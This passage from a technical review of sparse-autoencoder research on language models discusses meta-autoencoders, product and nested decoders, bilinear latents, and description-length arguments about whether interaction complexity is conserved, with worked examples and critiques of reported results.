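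Bart and colleagues also point out that a meta-autoencoder as large as the original dictionary would learn the same latents, and that a smaller one may just learn common combinations of something even simpler. They think their meta-latents are plausibly more atomic than the latents they came from, but don't claim that the meta-latents can't be decomposed further.

### Training against decomposable latents

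The explained variance can still serve as a rough measure for comparing dictionaries. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, used it this way on an ordinary autoencoder and on a design that nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. With 36,864 latents, meta-autoencoders explained 55% of the variance of the ordinary decoder directions and 42% of the nested ones. The ordinary figure rose with dictionary size, while the nested one stayed fairly constant. (The match with 55.47% is a coincidence, since these meta-autoencoders had one meta-latent for every four latents instead of every 21.)

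Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the measure into a training signal. The main autoencoder and the meta-autoencoder train in alternation, ten steps for the first and then five for the second. While the main one trains, each of its $n$ latents incurs a penalty for being easy to reconstruct:

$$p_i = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert d_i - \hat d_i\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

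Here $\hat d_i$ is the meta-autoencoder's current reconstruction of $d_i$, $\lambda_2$ is the penalty strength, and $\sigma^2$ sets how quickly the penalty fades as the reconstruction error grows. For a direction of length 1 and $\sigma^2 = 1$, a perfect reconstruction gives a penalty of 1, an error of 45% gives 0.64, and no reconstruction gives 0.37. The gradient pushes each direction away from its reconstruction, and the meta-autoencoder then adapts to the new directions.

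Levinson trained dictionaries of 20,480 latents with 1,800 meta-latents on one layer of GPT-2 Large, trying nine combinations of $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$. Levinson measured the average absolute phi coefficient over all pairs of latents, where phi is the correlation between two latents' on/off states. The best combination lowered this average by 7.5% compared with an autoencoder trained alone. Reconstruction error rose by 9.3%, but the effect on the language model was small. Inserting the reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss by 3.1%, compared with 2.5% for the autoencoder trained alone.

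Interpretability scores also improved by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248. To compute the scores, one language model describes a latent, and a judge uses the description to tell a real example from one whose most activating tokens have been replaced. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained latent scored higher in only 51.6% of matched pairs, so the average gain combines many increases and decreases.

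The co-occurrence result is weaker than it looks. Levinson chose the best of nine settings mainly by co-occurrence itself. The baseline autoencoder scored $2.27 \times 10^{-3}$, but four others trained alone averaged $2.15 \times 10^{-3}$. The jointly trained dictionary scored about $2.10 \times 10^{-3}$, only about 2% below that average. At the highest $\lambda_2$, co-occurrence rose by 3% to 4% for every value of $\sigma^2$, which contradicts Levinson's claim that the reduction grows steadily with $\lambda_2$.

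On Gemma 2 9B with 65,536 latents, the same setting raised interpretability scores by 8.6%, and no other setting gave a clear gain. Co-occurrence results were mixed across settings. These autoencoders had not fully converged, and Levinson calls the results directional.

Even a large fall in co-occurrence would not show that latents had become simpler, because mutually exclusive composites also rarely fire together. If the nine coloured shapes are equally common and six latents represent the individual colours and shapes, the phi coefficient is −0.5 for two colours or two shapes and 0 for a colour and a shape. Its average absolute value over the 15 pairs is 0.2. With nine composite latents, every pair has a coefficient of −1/8, so the average is 0.125. By this measure of the penalty's success, the composites are more atomic, yet the penalty itself would be higher for them because they are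 easy to build from six directions.

Levinson reports that joint training mainly reduced positive correlations. This rules out only part of the worry, because using a composite to replace two latents that often fire together also removes a positive correlation.

The examples have the same ambiguity. The ordinary autoencoder for Gemma had one latent for "cookies", and joint training produced separate latents for the food and for the files that websites store in a browser. Levinson calls a latent non-atomic when it blends unrelated contexts, so the split is an improvement by that standard. But a latent for "cookies" in a text about web privacy represents a particular token in a particular context, and Leask and colleagues would suspect such a latent of being a composite. Training a new meta-autoencoder on both dictionaries, as Bussmann and colleagues did for theirs, would test more directly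 whether the penalty made latents harder to decompose.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE++*, also train two autoencoders together, on models that process images, but they add the second autoencoder's reconstruction error to the loss. This rewards decoder directions that are easy to rebuild from shared parts, whereas Levinson's objective penalises them. *SAE++* aims to have "truck" and "jeep" both activate a higher-level entry for "vehicle", and reports more coherent groups of concepts than with earlier designs. A direction that "truck" and "jeep" share is a flaw if each latent should be an independent unit, but it is the only trace of "vehicle" in a dictionary that has no latent for it.

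## Smaller dictionaries with interactions or levels built in

An ordinary decoder can only add latents together, so a dictionary may need a separate latent for a combination such as Starbucks. Koromilas and colleagues designed PolySAE, whose decoder also multiplies latents, so in principle its dictionary can contain only simple ones. Bussmann and colleagues introduced Matryoshka autoencoders, which keep an additive decoder and instead train the general latents to reconstruct the input without the specific ones.

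### Products in the decoder

PolySAE has an ordinary encoder. Its decoder computes

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,d_i + \lambda_2 \sum_{i,j} f_i f_j\,d_{ij} + \lambda_3 \sum_{i,j,k} f_i f_j f_k\,d_{ijk}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is a direction for a pair of latents and $d_{ijk}$ a direction for three. Training sets $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ along with the other weights. If both are zero, the decoder is an ordinary one.

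Suppose "star" and "coffee" are active with strengths 2 and 3. The linear terms add $2d_{\text{star}} + 3d_{\text{coffee}}$, and the quadratic term adds a third direction with a weight proportional to $2 \times 3$, which is zero if either latent is off. Koromilas and colleagues say that this third direction lets the autoencoder distinguish Starbucks from a mere co-occurrence of stars and coffee. This is only partly right, because the product depends only on the two activations. Any other token that activated both latents at the same strengths would also have the Starbucks direction in its reconstruction. The method works to the extent that the two latents rarely fire on the same token for reasons other than Starbucks.

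A separate direction for every pair would be far too expensive. With 16,384 latents and the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 Small, the pairs alone would take about 103 billion numbers, while an ordinary autoencoder of that size has 25 million. PolySAE therefore builds all the pair directions from 64 shared ones, $c_1$ to $c_{64}$:

$$d_{ij} = \sum_{r=1}^{64} u_{ir}\,u_{jr}\,c_r$$

Each latent $i$ has a list of 768 numbers $u_{ir}$. The whole list determines the latent's own direction, and the first 64 numbers also determine how it interacts. The cubic term works the same way with another 64 shared directions. This adds 688,130 parameters (2.7%), most of them in the rewritten linear term and only 98,304 in the shared directions for products. Training on GPT-2 Small took 20% longer.

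Because of this sharing, the pairs are not independent. Changing how "star" interacts with "coffee" also changes how it interacts with "tea", as well as the direction of "star" itself. Koromilas and colleagues want this dependence because it favours reusable kinds of interaction over arbitrary ones. On GPT-2 Small, increasing the number of shared directions beyond 64 did not lower the reconstruction error.

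The sums also pair each latent with itself. A "star" latent that fires alone contributes its square and its cube, so its contribution changes nonlinearly with its activation, while an ordinary latent's contribution changes linearly. Some of PolySAE's benefit could come from this nonlinearity rather than from interactions between latents.

### Better probing at the same size

Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with SAEs with ordinary decoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma 2 2B, using TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka sparsity schemes on each model. Every dictionary had 16,384 latents, with 64 active per token. The main test was probing on six sets of texts, with labels such as a text's language, a person's profession and the sentiment of a review. For each task, they picked the latent whose average activation differed most between the classes, then fitted a classifier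 to that latent alone.

PolySAE had the higher average F1 score in all 12 comparisons, with a mean gain of about 8 percentage points. For TopK on Gemma 2 2B, the average rose only from 67.7 to 68.4, and scores fell on two of the six tasks.

They also report how much each score rises when the classifier may use five latents. Adding that rise to the single-latent score gives PolySAE's advantage for a reader who looks at five:

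| Model | Advantage with one latent (points) | Advantage with five latents (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Pythia-410M | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 8.5 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.3 | 0.3 |

Each figure is an average over the three sparsity schemes. For TopK on Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary autoencoder overtakes PolySAE, 84.6 to 77.6, once the classifier can use five latents. On GPT-2 Small and Gemma, then, much of PolySAE's benefit comes from gathering into one latent what the ordinary dictionary spreads over several. On the two Pythia models the advantage remains, so this can't be the whole explanation there.

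It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from multiplication. PolySAE's training keeps the columns of the table of numbers $u_{ir}$ perpendicular and of length 1. Any ordinary linear decoder with independent rows can be written in this form, so the constraint doesn't limit what the linear term can represent. But it changes training, and removing it on GPT-2 Small lowered the F1 score from 77.9 to 75.0. All versions in that test had product terms. A version with the constraint and with $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ fixed at zero would show what the products add.

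### Did the products save any latents?

The main comparison can't show whether interactions make a smaller dictionary sufficient, because both kinds of dictionary had the same number of latents. But if products of latents replace separate latents for compounds such as "Starbucks", PolySAE should have some of its 16,384 latents to spare, and it could use them to lower its error.

The reconstruction error was slightly higher with PolySAE in seven of the 12 comparisons, unchanged in two and lower in three. For TopK on GPT-2 Small it rose from 0.52 to 0.55. Replacing the network's activations with the reconstructions affected its predictions about equally with PolySAE and with the ordinary autoencoder. Since an ordinary decoder is a special case of PolySAE's, the best possible PolySAE can't have a higher error than the best ordinary autoencoder, so the small increases must come from training.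 But the results give no sign that the products freed capacity for anything else.

One reason to expect composites to survive in PolySAE is that the incentive Till described is still there. PolySAE doesn't need a "Starbucks" latent, but having one would use only one of the 64 active latents per token, while "star" and "coffee" use two. Training a meta-autoencoder on PolySAE's linear directions, or stitching its latents into an ordinary dictionary as Leask and colleagues did, could show whether PolySAE has fewer composites.

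One further experiment varied the dictionary size, from about 2,000 to 16,000 latents. PolySAE had the higher probing scores at every sparsity level, and its scores varied less with size. This is encouraging for small dictionaries, but Koromilas and colleagues show the sizes only as a shaded range, so readers can't compare a small PolySAE with a large ordinary autoencoder. Single-latent scores also don't necessarily improve with size, because a larger dictionary may split a concept that a smaller one represents with a single latent. A fuller comparison would still need to measure how large an ordinary dictionary must be to match PolySAE's error at the same L0.

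### Checking the learned pairs

The products might still capture real combinations even if they don't reduce the number of latents. Koromilas and colleagues used the decoder's weights to compute an interaction strength for each pair of latents. They had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 of the 292,361 pairs with non-negligible strength, from 0 to 1, on how well example sentences matched the concept the two latents implied together. It rated 8,550 pairs, or 12%, above 0.9. Examples include "surgery" with "transgender" for gender reassignment surgery, and the ending "-ers" with "administration" for "administrators".

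If each of those 8,550 combinations needed its own latent, the dictionary would have to grow by half. Interactions would then avoid adding many latents, but the ratings don't establish this. Both latents fire in the sentences used, so those sentences would often contain both ideas whatever the decoder had learned about the pair. Koromilas and colleagues don't give ratings for pairs that fire together but have negligible interaction strength, which would be a fair baseline.

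They also found that interaction strength has almost no correlation with how often two latents fire together ($r = 0.06$). In an ordinary autoencoder, the covariance of two latents' activations correlates strongly with how often they fire together ($r = 0.82$). They conclude that the products capture composition and not just frequency. The low correlation does show that the strengths don't simply copy co-occurrence, but random weights would also have a correlation near zero. The high correlation for the ordinary autoencoder is expected, because covariance is itself a measure of how latents fire together.

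The strong pairs that rarely fire together, which Koromilas and colleagues find especially interesting, need the most caution. The formula for $d_{ij}$ gives every pair a direction, including pairs that never occur on any input, which raises the same problem as states that no input produces. If "star" interacts strongly with "coffee" and "coffee" with some third latent, the shared numbers may give "star" and the third latent a large strength that was never tested against data.

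A steering experiment tested whether the learned directions affect the model. For 27 concepts, the researchers added the decoder directions of two latents, $d_i + d_j$, to GPT-2 Small's activations and checked how highly the model ranked a target word. With PolySAE's directions, the target word ranked higher than without steering in 230 of 324 cases and lower in three. PolySAE did better than the ordinary autoencoder on 21 of the 27 concepts.

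But $d_i + d_j$ is a plain sum and omits the pair direction $d_{ij}$, which is supposed to represent the combination. The experiment therefore shows that PolySAE's linear directions are good for steering, but does not test PolySAE's products. One example suggests that sums alone can capture much of a combination. The model was asked to complete a sentence about a controversial cross-border pipeline. Steered with PolySAE's "Canada" and "oil" directions, it named Keystone XL, the target. Steered with the ordinary autoencoder's directions, it named the Trans Mountain pipeline, which also carries Canadian oil. The 27 concepts came from the researchers' list of PolySAE's own interactions, which may also have favoured PolySAE.

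### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka autoencoders take their name from Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann and colleagues put the latents in a fixed order and choose several sizes $m$. The first $m$ latents have to reconstruct the activations by themselves, and the loss adds up the errors for all the sizes:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \Big\lVert x - b_{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\,d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

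For Gemma 2 2B, the dictionary sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while those in the last group contribute to only one. The early latents are therefore general ones that are useful on many inputs.

This discourages absorption. Suppose "starts with S" is in the first group and "short" is in the last, with perpendicular directions of length 1. If the "starts with S" latent stays off on the word "short", four of the five reconstructions lack both directions, and each has a squared error of 2 instead of 1. This frees one place among the active latents, but it can usually go only to a feature that was too weak to get a place before, so absorption rarely reduces the total error across the five reconstructions.

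The effect on composites depends on the sizes of the levels. For Smith's coloured shapes, a first level of six latents can represent the three colours and three shapes. These reconstruct every input exactly, so a "blue square" latent in a later level would have no error left to remove. A first level of nine latents could instead learn the nine composites, which also reconstruct everything and have a lower L0. If the network has a separate Starbucks direction, a later latent can add just the part that "star" and "coffee" miss, while the two general latents stay on. The combination and its parts then each have a latent, but L0 is higher.

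On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

Training took about 50% longer. The loss of two points of explained variance is small compared with the benefit of letting a reader check a first letter with one latent instead of three. At higher L0, the reconstructions disturbed the language model no more than those from ordinary autoencoders did.

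The evidence on composition is less direct. Bussmann and colleagues measured how similar each latent's direction is to its nearest neighbour's and found lower similarities in the nested dictionaries. Composites raise this measure. For example, "blue square" and "blue circle" have a similarity of 0.5, whereas the separate colours and shapes have none. But absorption raises it too, since an absorbing latent contains its parent's direction. Either fewer composites or less absorption could therefore account for the lower similarities, and for the finding that meta-autoencoders explained less of the nested dictionaries. Nested training clearly reduced absorption, but it may or may not have reduced the number of composites.

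It also brings back hedging, a fault of small dictionaries in which correlated features get mixed. Chanin and colleagues found hedging in the first level, which is in effect a narrow autoencoder. Absorption subtracts the child from what the parent's latent reads, while hedging adds it, so they gave the inner levels less weight in the loss to make the two effects cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level recovered the features almost perfectly. On Gemma 2 2B, with five levels, they got better results on several measures by giving each level about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one. They also show that a single weight can't always balance the two effects for every feature.

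Other tests of nested dictionaries gave mixed results. In *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on the measures of latent quality, although another design reconstructed better. Bussmann and colleagues found no clear advantage, and a slight disadvantage at high L0, on models trained to play chess and Othello, where researchers also know what the network should represent. On Gemma 2 2B, they report that Matryoshka autoencoders did better than BatchTopK at single-latent probing, but Koromilas and colleagues found them 3.9 points worse. The second study took its probing tasks from the same benchmark but used a different layer and a smaller dictionary.

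A Matryoshka autoencoder still has 65,536 latents, but it contains a small dictionary inside the large one. This lets it gain specific latents while the general ones lose less breadth.

### Products in the encoder

Multiplication can also go into the encoder. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (Kurochkin, Aksenov et al., 2025) arranges the latents in small grids. The encoder computes a linear reading $u$ for each row and $v$ for each column. The latent where they meet has activation $\sqrt{uv}$ if both are positive and zero otherwise, so it is a conjunction of the two. In one version, 1,024 four-by-four grids produce 16,384 latents from 8,192 readings.

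The decoder still has a direction for every latent, so the design reduces computation only in the encoder. It cut encoder computation by more than 40%, while explained variance fell by less than 1%. Kurochkin and colleagues also found less absorption than in TopK autoencoders.

The parts were harder to interpret than their combinations. One row responded to the suffix "-like", to compass directions and to spiritual matters. Combined with a column for geographical descriptions, it gave a clean latent for directional terms. The same row and a column for names and abbreviations gave a latent for steroids and hormones, a topic in neither the row's description nor the column's. This resembles the grid of arbitrary rows and columns that gives a billion states order two. When a design requires a few parts to generate many combinations, training may produce parts that are efficient but mean little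 on their own. PolySAE doesn't force its latents into such grids, but its loss doesn't guarantee simple parts either.

Bilinear autoencoders also multiply readings of the activation vector, but they reconstruct the products of its entries rather than the vector itself. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) define a latent as the product of two linear readings, $(l \cdot x)(r \cdot x)$. The latents' contributions add up to a reconstruction of the table of all products $x_i x_j$. For GPT-2 Small that table would have 589,824 entries, but training never has to write it out, because the loss can be calculated from the latents' activations and the overlaps between latents.

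Such latents can save entries when a feature is continuous, like the position on a circle that an ordinary dictionary tiles with many latents. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are perpendicular directions in the plane of the circle, the single latent

$$(w_1 \cdot x)^2 + (w_2 \cdot x)^2$$

has the same value all the way round. It detects that the input lies on the circle, and the position can then be read from the two projections. The drawback is that $x$ and $-x$ give the same products, so a bilinear latent can't distinguish two features that the network stores in opposite directions.

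*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of the autoencoder on a small Qwen 3.5 model. The first allowed each latent a single squared reading, the second let each latent combine a few squares from a shared list, and the third allowed any combination. The error fell as the latents became less restricted. In the second version, five dimensions were enough to capture most latents well, whereas the unrestricted latents in the third used many dimensions and were harder to interpret. The comparison supports giving latents more than one direction, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary latents each of them replaces.

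In the same experiments, Dooms and colleagues trained autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. Matched latents agreed by only 15% to 50%, but the spaces of products that the whole dictionaries covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Two dictionaries can therefore capture nearly the same interactions but divide them into different latents.

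## Whether interaction complexity is conserved

A composite latent lowers the interaction order of some functions and makes the dictionary larger, so it is tempting to conclude that complexity never goes away and only changes place. That conclusion needs two premises:

1. A single measure covers both the dictionary and the interactions among its latents.
2. For a given network, that measure has the same value before and after someone adds latents.

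If the total complexity of the dictionary and the interactions is conserved, a composite latent can't simplify a description, because whatever it removes from the interactions it must add to the dictionary. Researchers could then only choose how to divide the complexity between the two. A weaker claim is that the total can't fall below some minimum. In that case, some dictionaries are wasteful and others are not, so it makes sense to search for better ones.

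### Order, terms and breadth

Interaction order leaves out the dictionary, so on its own it fails the first premise. One repair is to also count the order of the rules that compute the latents. If a function has order $r$ in the latents, and each latent has order at most $s$ in the underlying features, then the function has order at most $rs$ in the features. For $xy$, this product is $2 \times 1$ when the dictionary has only $x$ and $y$, and $1 \times 2$ when the function is read from a latent for $xy$. But the product is only an upper bound on the function's order, and it can change with the dictionary. With nine composite latents for coloured shapes, "blue" is a sum of three latents of order two, so $rs = 2$, which is double the order of "blue" itself.

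The number of terms is a worse measure because it depends on whether the features are written as 0/1 or ±1 variables. Suppose a hundred functions each include the parity of the same ten features. In 0/1 variables, writing out the parity each time takes 102,300 terms. A parity latent takes 1,023 terms to define and one term for each use, or 1,123 in all, so it saves about 99% of the terms. In ±1 variables, the total is 100 terms without the latent and 101 with it, so the latent adds 1%.

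Breadth depends on the questions people ask. There are 15 natural questions about the coloured shapes: six about a single colour or shape, such as "Is it blue?", and nine about a combination, such as "Is it a blue square?". Adding up the latents needed to answer each question once gives the following totals.

| Dictionary | Latents | L0 | Highest order | Total breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | 2 | 24 |
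| Coloured shapes | 9 | 1 | 1 | 27 |
| Both sets | 15 | 3 | 1 | 15 |

The dictionary with both sets has the lowest breadth and needs no products, but it is the largest and least sparse. How the first two dictionaries rank depends on whether the questions are only about colours or only about combinations.

### What stays exactly the same

There is a true conservation law nearby. A formula that can express every function of $N$ states needs $N$ adjustable coefficients, in any dictionary that distinguishes the states. For the nine coloured shapes, the smaller dictionary divides them into one constant, four single-latent terms and four products (the third colour and third shape are redundant). The larger one has a constant and eight single-latent terms. For 20 unrestricted features, the dictionary of conjunctions in two blocks gives

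$$1 + 2{,}046 + 1{,}046{,}529 = 2^{20}$$

with the three numbers counting terms of order zero, one and two. Adding latents moves coefficients from higher orders to lower ones and leaves the total alone.

This is probably the best support for the conservation claim, but the law is about the family of all functions. It gives the same $N$ for a simple rule and a table of coin tosses, and it doesn't count the complexity of the latents themselves. A network computes particular functions, for which the number of non-zero coefficients can change a great deal, as it does for parity.

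Counting products gives a minimum dictionary size for each order, which is a weaker claim than conservation. A dictionary can exceed the minimum without lowering the worst-case order. For example, adding a latent for $x_1x_2$ to a dictionary of 20 on/off features lets the product of all 20 be written with 19 factors, so the order of the hardest function falls from 20 to 19. Adding $x_1x_3$ as well leaves it at 19, because both new latents are off whenever $x_1$ is off, and the product of the other 19 features then still needs all 19 factors.

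### Explanations as messages

Bits are the most promising common unit, since one can in principle use them to measure descriptions of a dictionary, its activations and a formula. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a way to send a network's activations to a receiver. The sender transmits the latents' activations for each token, and the decoder once. The receiver runs the decoder to rebuild the network's activations to an agreed accuracy. The description length is the number of bits in the message, and the best autoencoder has the shortest message at that accuracy.

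If $L_0$ latents are active out of $D$, each needs $\log_2 D$ bits to name it and $B$ bits for its strength, so the message for one token takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

bits. A public autoencoder for GPT-2 Small has 25,000 latents with 65 active. At 7 bits per activation, this comes to 1,405 bits, against 5,376 for sending all 768 activations directly. The comparison favours the autoencoder a little, because its reconstruction loses 7% of the variance.

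A short message can still be hard to read, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several latents together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. For example, "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "big blue bouncy ball". They require this because a dictionary has far too many pairs of latents for a person to keep in mind. An ordinary decoder meets the requirement, but the product terms of Koromilas and colleagues break it. The requirement also limits the code, since the sender must encode each latent separately and can't use one latent's activation to shorten the message about another. Ayonrinde and colleagues allow one exception, trees in which a child latent can be active only if its parent is, because a person can understand each tree by itself.

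Under independent additivity, a combination with its own direction, like Starbucks, must have its own latent, which fixes part of the trade-off between dictionary size and interaction order in advance. This requirement applies only to the reconstruction, so the latents' effects on the network's output may still interact.

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. They trained autoencoders of different widths and sparsities, kept those with the same test error, rounded the activations to about 5 bits, and computed the description lengths. Narrow dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits and used most of their bits to encode activation strengths. Very wide ones with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits and needed many bits to identify the active latents. Dictionaries in between gave the shortest descriptions,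 and their latents looked like pen strokes that several digits could share.

This result is appealing because a person might also divide a digit into strokes. However, it comes from one image dataset at one error tolerance, and the strokes were judged by eye to be the meaningful parts. The calculation also leaves out the bits needed to store the decoder. MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels, so at 8 bits per number, every thousand latents would add about 105 bits per image. Including these bits would favour narrower dictionaries.

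A similar calculation is possible for the GPT-2 dictionaries that Leask and colleagues trained, although their errors differ. If the error is spread evenly over the 768 dimensions, the formula used for the meta-latent estimate implies that lowering it by a factor of $q$ saves about $384 \log_2 q$ bits in encoding what the autoencoder leaves out.

| Dictionary size | Bits per token for the latents | Bits saved on the error | Change in the total |
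|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 584 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,536 | 695 | 113 | −2 |
| 6,144 | 858 | 284 | −10 |
| 24,576 | 926 | 396 | −54 |
| 98,304 | 1,035 | 482 | −30 |

The dictionary grows by a factor of 128, but the total number of bits barely changes. This balance is partly luck, since a tighter code or a different precision would change it. More importantly, the bits have moved between naming latents and correcting errors, and the table doesn't include any measure of interactions.

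### When a composite shortens the message

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply their measure to a small example of feature splitting. Two features, A and B, are each on or off. One dictionary has a latent for each. The other has Till's three latents, for "A and B", "A but not B" and "B but not A". Both reconstruct perfectly. A latent that is on with probability $p$ costs

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

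bits per input under the best code.

Suppose features A and B are each on for 10% of inputs. Two latents, one per feature, take $2H(0.1) = 0.938$ bits. Three latents, one for A alone, one for B alone and one for both together, take $H(0.01) + 2H(0.09) = 0.954$ bits if the features are independent and so occur together on 1% of inputs. If they occur together on 8%, the three latents take $H(0.08) + 2H(0.02) = 0.685$ bits.

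| | Together on 1% of inputs | Together on 8% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 with two latents | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| L0 with three latents | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Bits with two latents | 0.938 | 0.938 |
| Bits with three latents | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| Joint entropy | 0.938 | 0.680 |

L0 falls in both cases, so training for sparsity favours the composite. The number of bits rises in one case and falls in the other, which refutes the second premise for this measure. The two dictionaries use the same number of bits when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of inputs, a correlation of 0.16.

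The last row of the table explains the difference. Joint entropy is the least number of bits, on average, that the sender needs to tell the friend which features are on when free to encode them all together. It depends only on how often each state occurs, so it is the same for any two dictionaries that distinguish the same states, which makes it a second exact conservation law. But independent additivity requires the sender to encode latents one at a time, which takes extra bits whenever they are correlated. A composite removes most of these extra bits when features are strongly correlated, but independent features have none to remove, so a composite can only lengthen the description.

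The correlation need not be between the two parts of the composite. In the coloured shapes, colour and shape are independent, yet nine latents take 4.5 bits and six take 5.5. Encoding "red", "green" and "blue" separately uses extra bits because it doesn't exploit the fact that exactly one of them is on, and the nine-latent code uses fewer extra bits of this kind. In other cases, composites are worse in dictionary size, L0 and bits. Suppose two families have nine features each, with three of each family active on every input. The 18 separate latents have an L0 of 6. If the dictionary instead has 81 latents for pairs, each firing when both its parts are on, L0 is 9. The formula for one token gives 67 bits for the separate latents and 120 for the pairs.

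Minimizing description length and maximizing sparsity also lead to different codes for hierarchical features. If half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, latents for "bird" and "animal but not a bird" take 1.62 bits and have an L0 of 0.5. Sending "animal" first, and "bird" only when "animal" is active, takes 1.5 bits and has an L0 of 0.75. Ayonrinde and colleagues find that the second code is always at least as short. Feature absorption produces the first code, so minimizing description length discourages absorption.

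These figures depend only on which features occur together, not on what the network does with them. If features A and B occur independently but affect the output jointly, a composite feature would lower the interaction order but lengthen the message. If they usually occur together but have separate effects, a composite would shorten the message, but there would be no interaction to remove. So description length, as Ayonrinde and colleagues define it, does not satisfy the first premise either.

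One can extend description length to include the formula that predicts the output. With 25,000 latents, naming one takes 14.6 bits and naming a pair takes 28.2, so replacing a product of two latents with a single composite latent saves 13.6 bits in each formula that uses it. Writing out the composite's direction takes 6,144 bits, at 8 bits for each of 768 numbers. Counting only these bits, adding the composite shortens the total description only if more than about 450 formulas use it. If its direction is exactly the sum of two others, naming those two is enough to specify it, and the total is shorter from the third formula onwards. The combined length of the dictionary and formulas is therefore not conserved, and how it changes depends on how often the combination is useful and whether its direction is new.

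The length of the shortest possible description of everything the network computes does not depend on the dictionary. A dictionary and its formulas together must be at least that long, but they can be longer.

### The cost of the decoder

Ayonrinde and colleagues use their formula to argue against the extreme dictionary in which every input has its own latent. They give one latent to every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, and report a description length of 13,993 bits per token. The correct figure is 2,006 bits, because naming one sequence takes $128 \log_2 50{,}257 \approx 1{,}999$ bits and their formula adds 7 bits for the latent's strength. A reader of the online version of *Interpretability as Compression* asked about the discrepancy and was told that the calculation had multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. The ordinary autoencoder's message is still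 shorter, at 1,405 bits, but by a factor of 1.4 instead of ten.

The argument has a larger problem. Nobody needs latents for sequences that never occur. A dictionary with one latent for each of a billion tokens in a dataset would cost only $7 + \log_2 10^9 \approx 37$ bits per token by the same formula, far less than the ordinary autoencoder. The missing expense is in the decoder. For $n$ tokens, activations of $d$ dimensions and $b$ bits per number, the whole message takes

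$$n\,L_0\,(B + \log_2 D) + D\,d\,b$$

bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues drop the second term because the sender transmits the decoder only once. For 25,000 latents this is reasonable, since 154 million bits shared among a billion tokens is 0.15 bits each. When every token has its own latent, the dictionary grows as fast as the data, and the decoder adds 6,144 bits per token. The total is then larger than that of sending the activations with no autoencoder at all. If complexity has moved into the dictionary, this second term is where it should appear, and the formula for one token can't show it.

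The full expression also determines how often a single composite latent must be used to shorten the message. Adding one latent to the 25,000 lengthens the names by a total of 0.00375 bits per token and adds 6,144 bits to the decoder. Each time the latent replaces two others, it saves about 21.6 bits. Over a billion tokens, it must do so about 174,000 times, or on one token in 5,750, before the message gets shorter. A code with short names for common latents would lower this threshold for rare combinations. Names take up many bits in other models too. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which compares ordinary autoencoders with ones whose latents come in small blocks, finds that specifying what is active takes up the largest part of the description, and that this part grows with the dictionary.

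Training could penalize new latents directly. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) adds to the usual loss a term for each latent equal to its largest activation on any input, which is zero only if the latent never fires. An L1 penalty does not separately penalize the use of a new latent, so it continues to favour new composites as long as the dictionary has room for them.

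### Who pays

A total in bits counts every bit the same, regardless of who has to store or use it. In the story of the two friends, the encoder, which has to detect the combination, stays with the sender, so its weights don't count toward the length of the message. But anyone who wants to predict when "blue square" will fire needs its encoder weights, which are another 768 numbers.

A person then has to explain each latent. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include this cost in a more general account. They divide the length of an explanation into the wiring between a model's parts, the parts themselves, and the work of interpreting the parts in human terms. Breaking a complicated part into simpler ones moves information into the wiring. They call a change compressive if the wiring and parts together get no longer, and the whole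 explanation improves only if

$$\text{saving on wiring and parts} \;\ge\; \text{increase in interpretation cost}$$

If complexity were strictly conserved, the left-hand side could not be reduced. Gauderis and colleagues expect real reductions to be possible, because networks probably compute functions that break up into many small steps with few inputs each. The effort of interpretation is the hardest part to estimate, since it depends on what the interpreter already knows. Once "blue" and "square" have labels, "blue square" needs almost no further explanation, but someone has to look at examples to interpret a latent for "the" in machine learning texts. Nine composites that follow a clear pattern may therefore take less effort to interpret than six parts that don't, while millions of composites with no evident pattern would take far more effort than the interactions they replaced.

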